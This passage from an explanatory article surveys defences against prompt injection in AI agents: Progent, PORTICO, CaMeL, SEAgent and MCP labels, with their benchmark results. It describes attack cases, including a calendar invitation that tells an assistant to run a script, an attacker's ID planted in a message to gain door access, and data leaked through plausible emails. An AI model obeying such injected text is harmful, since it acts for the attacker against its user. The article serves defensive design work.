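Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another injection benchmark. Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the policies.

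The researchers set Progent to approve every new permission automatically, to simulate a careless user. This makes the low rates more impressive, but it also means the solver's check blocked nothing, so the rates reflect GPT-4o's ability to draft good policies. The first policy, without updates, reduced the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Refusing all new permissions was slightly safer than approving them all, and a reviewer with strong security awareness brought the rate to 0%.

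Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so Progent would interrupt users far less than a host that asks before every call. But an attacker needs the user to accept those few prompts.

The researchers also tested Progent with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign. Today's models resist most injections on their own, so Progent would have fewer attacks left to stop. Its main advantage is that its limits still apply when a model fails to resist an injection.

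Progent can't stop an attack that uses only calls the task needs. If the user asks for an email to Alice, an injection may still change the email's text. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely fitted the user's request.

### Permissions that end with the job

An agent that needs a file for one step may keep access to it for the rest of the task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes PORTICO, a system that withdraws such permissions from coding agents.

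Suppose an agent has to add a timeout setting to `api.py` and pass it on to `serialization.py`. A written contract for the task gives the agent the first file and its test from the start, makes the second file available on request, and forbids reading the project's packaging notes. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle, a temporary reference that permits access to it. Once the test passes, PORTICO removes the handle from the model's options and rejects any attempt to reuse it. Only a trusted event, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself or a person's decision, can end the permission. The model can't end or extend it by writing that the job is done.

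This is Hardy's capability, except that it expires. In the notes program, a request to run the backup script could create a handle that works only for that script and expires when the script finishes. If the model then read an invitation containing malicious instructions, it would have no handle left to carry them out.

The main tests used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model, and ran each task five times.

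| Access given to the agent | Runs with a forbidden effect, in 17 tasks with tempting but forbidden resources | Success in 37 tasks that need extra resources |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed allowlist | 82% | 97% |
| Simple sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO without grants | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO with grants | 0% | 87% |

The contract both set PORTICO's limits and defined what counted as forbidden. The zeros therefore confirm that PORTICO enforces its contract, but they are not evidence that people can write good contracts for everyday work. The drop from 97% to 87% is more informative because it measures what users would lose even with contracts written carefully for the test.

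To test revocation separately, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issues the same permissions but never withdraws them. After the permission should have ended, the agent could reread the file in all ten runs without revocation and in none with it. This result follows almost directly from the design, since a permission keeps working until it is withdrawn, and it doesn't show how often an agent would misuse a permission left in place.

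Revoking permissions can prevent jobs from finishing. In 42 additional runs on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 jobs and the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts had ended a permission too early or provided no way to renew it. In a test with three tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three under PORTICO and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one. The results were the same without revocation.

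Withdrawing access to a file doesn't remove its text from the model's context, so a model that has already read a password in the file can still put it in an email.

### A plan that outside text can't change

Data-flow designs deal with this problem by recording where text came from and restricting where it can go. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this with two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls it an instance of the Dual LLM pattern, an idea Simon Willison published in 2023. A request passes through four steps:

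1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan, a short program that names the tools to call and their order.
2. An interpreter runs the plan one step at a time.
3. If a step requires reading outside text, for instance to find the time in an invitation, a second, quarantined model extracts the value. This model only processes text and can't change the plan.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the arguments came from and whether the policy permits data of that origin there.

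An injected instruction can therefore corrupt a value, but it can't add a call to the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injection can still send private data in a plausible email, whereas CaMeL can refuse to put that data in the message.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that, on AgentDojo, CaMeL was substantially more secure than several simpler defences, such as limiting the list of tools or marking outside text in the prompt, and had a comparatively modest effect on task completion. Shi and colleagues still criticise CaMeL for reducing task completion and for requiring developers to change the agent's internals. Progent only needs a check between the agent and its tools.

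CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes as a weakness. A Python error can change which step runs next, so an attacker who can cause an error may influence the plan without supplying any argument. The paper recommends a small, purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that always end.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on CaMeL that doesn't change the agent's plan. A homeowner asks an agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker has added a line to the message with a different ID, and the agent lets the attacker in. A stricter policy could have refused any ID taken from a message, but it would also have refused the daughter's ID.

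### Labels on tools

Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, meaning rules that the programs they govern can't loosen. Each tool has five labels describing what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how much harm it could do, whether its results may contain hostile text, and whether those results are private. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between the user, the agent and the tools. Before each call, it searches the graph for a path that matches a policy.

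SEAgent's main policy against injections denies a call if there is a path from a tool that returns unchecked outside text to one that can write or execute something with moderate or serious consequences. The path from `read_calendar` through the model to `run_script` is one example. SEAgent tries the most specific policies first and allows the call if none matches, so it can let through a harmful call that no policy covers. Progent would block that call.

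Under SEAgent's path rule, once the agent has read the calendar, it can't call `run_script` for the rest of that request, even if the user named the script. Unlike CaMeL, the rule doesn't trace individual values, so it is easier to build into an existing agent but blocks more legitimate work.

SEAgent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.1% to 0% and stopped every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent. However, Ji and colleagues measured task completion on other benchmarks rather than AgentDojo, and a policy this broad may have blocked many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks too.

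On API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks, the share of correct tool calls rose from 70% to 75% for tasks with one tool, fell from 79% to 71% for tasks with two, and rose from 63% to 68% for longer ones. SEAgent raised two false alarms, both when the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. The researchers would avoid these by labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted, which is questionable because almost anyone can edit the site.

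When the researchers turned on SEAgent's memory for a different version of the test, correct calls in two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%. They call the loss modest because the average over all tasks fell only from 73% to 68%. They left the labels and policies out of their test with several cooperating agents, so that test's good results don't measure how the policies affect performance.

### One policy for the notes program

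Suppose the notes program gains a fifth tool, `save_note`, which stores text as a new note. The developer wants to allow text from a calendar entry in a note but not in a script.

| Value in the call | From the user's request | From a calendar entry |
|---|---|---|
| Text for `save_note` | Allow | Allow, and store the label with the note |
| Path for `export_file` | Allow within the documents folder | Refuse |
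| Script for `run_script` | Allow | Ask the user, or refuse if nobody is there |

The user types, "Save the agenda for Thursday's meeting as a note, then run my backup script." The meeting invitation contains the agenda and an instruction for the assistant to run `sync_all`.

In a design like CaMeL, the planning model reads only the user's sentence and plans to call `read_calendar`, then `save_note`, then `run_script` with the value `backup`. The host labels the calendar's text as outside data. `save_note` is allowed to accept that text, so the attacker's line ends up in a note, where it has no immediate effect. The name `backup` came from the user, so the host runs that script.

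Now suppose the user types, "Do whatever is on my calendar for Thursday." The plan has to take the script's name from the invitation, so the value `sync_all` has the outside label. The host pauses the call and asks the user to approve it, showing the script's name and the invitation it came from. LayerX's calendar attack would have stopped here if the user had refused.

The policy must also cover the decision to make a call. If the user says, "Run my backup script if the invitation mentions a backup", the script's name comes from the user, but whoever wrote the invitation decides whether the script runs. Checking only the argument would miss this. The host has to label the condition too, and treat any call that depends on it as influenced by the invitation.

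### Who writes the policy

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them. It adds that hostile text in a tool's result may cause an update that loosens the policy. Progent's solver turns such an update into a request for approval, so the protection depends on whoever answers it. Santos-Grueiro likewise found that PORTICO inherits the errors in its contracts, which block necessary work if they are too narrow and expose too much if they are too broad. The study didn't measure how long a contract takes to write.

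Users of a desktop assistant won't write a contract before each request, so most of the labels and rules have to come from others. The host's developer can label the built-in tools and write a few fixed rules, and a company can add its own. Progent supports such rules, and the policy for a single request can't override what they forbid. Plugins are harder to label because the developer, who knows best what a plugin returns, may also be the attacker.

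A model can reasonably draft a policy if it reads only trusted text while doing so and an ordinary program enforces the result, but the draft may still be wrong. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 label 80 tools and compared its labels with people's. Overall agreement was 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but agreement on potential harm, a label the policies rely on heavily, was only 0.77. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low-risk, whereas people rated it as moderate because it could lead users to phishing sites. A person can review and correct 80 labels once, but nobody will review a new policy for every request, so a developer should put the most serious prohibitions in the fixed rules.

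### When the user wants outside data to decide

People often ask assistants to act on something a stranger wrote, such as an invoice or a list of tasks. Labels can't distinguish the daughter's ID from the attacker's, because both came from the same message. Refusing all such requests would make the assistant much less useful, but if the host allows them, the attack works.

The host can ask the user about the specific value and its source. "Give door access to the ID in this message?" is a better question than "Allow `grant_access`?", though the user still has to know the right ID. It is safer to let the outside text choose only among values the user has already approved. For example, the door program could accept an ID from a message only if it belongs to someone in the family's contacts.

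When one of its policies requires asking the user, SEAgent shows the path the information took and offers to refuse the call (the default), allow it once or always allow the pattern. If the user chooses "always", SEAgent adds a permanent rule for that path, which takes priority over the more general prohibition. A user who chooses "always" so that one calendar entry can start a script could therefore let every later invitation do the same.

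### Labels and summaries

A host can easily label a tool's result, but the model may then mix that result with other text. If the model summarizes ten notes and one invitation, no program can reliably determine which words the invitation influenced. The cautious rule is to give the summary the label of its least trusted source. Under this rule, almost everything in a long conversation will eventually count as outside data, and the host will have to ask the user about nearly every high-effect call.

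SEAgent avoids this by clearing both the context and the graph after each request. If it cleared only the graph, an instruction from a web page could remain in the context and take effect later without its label. SEAgent stores earlier messages and results with their origins, and a model selects the ones that the next request needs. That model can't rewrite them, so each one keeps its label, but the original texts take up more space than a summary would.

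Labels can also disappear when the program saves text. The attacker's line in the notes program is harmless at first, but a week later `search_notes` might return it as if the user had written it. To prevent this, the program has to store the label with the note and reapply it whenever it returns the text. If the user exports the note to an ordinary file and another program reads it, the label will probably be lost.

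### Labels in MCP

MCP's four existing annotations describe what a tool does, but can't mark a particular result as private or untrusted. The proposal SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add labels for trust and sensitivity. A host could use them to stop data marked as private from reaching a tool that sends data out. In the draft, a session's sensitivity can rise but not fall.

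Model Context Protocol (2026) connects such proposals with what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. With suitable labels, a host could detect when a conversation combines all three and require approval before any data leaves. But plugins would supply these labels, as they do the existing annotations, so the protocol's maintainers advise hosts to use them as one input and rely on network controls or sandboxes for guarantees. A host can also ignore a label that marks a plugin as trustworthy and treat everything the plugin returns as outside data.

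Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* from April 2026 still listed SEP-1913 as a draft. The charter also leaves open whether the protocol should label tools' results at all. The group that discusses these questions can only make recommendations. Under the schedule in the Model Context Protocol Blog, proposals for the March 2027 revision must be final by mid-January. Proposals that miss this date must wait for a later revision, and the next one is planned for September.

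### Use in desktop products

Progent, PORTICO, CaMeL and SEAgent are research systems, and the papers discussed here mention no desktop product that uses any of them. Vendors could be using similar methods without publishing them. In March, according to Model Context Protocol, no MCP host even showed a tool's annotations in its approval prompts.

Some products apply narrower rules based on where data came from. When Dispatch starts a coding task in a folder that a Cowork task could have changed, Claude Code ignores that folder's settings. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive tool results, much as CaMeL's planner doesn't receive outside text. But the model that chooses Claude Code's tool calls still receives outside text, and the classifier has no labels showing where each call's arguments came from.

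Users may be able to use Progent before vendors adopt it. Shi and colleagues protected OpenHands, an existing coding agent, by directing its traffic through a separate program that checks calls to MCP servers. Attacks on OpenHands then succeeded about 1% of the time. The program can't check tools built into the agent, which in many coding agents include the one that runs shell commands. PORTICO also comes with an MCP server that developers can try with existing coding agents.
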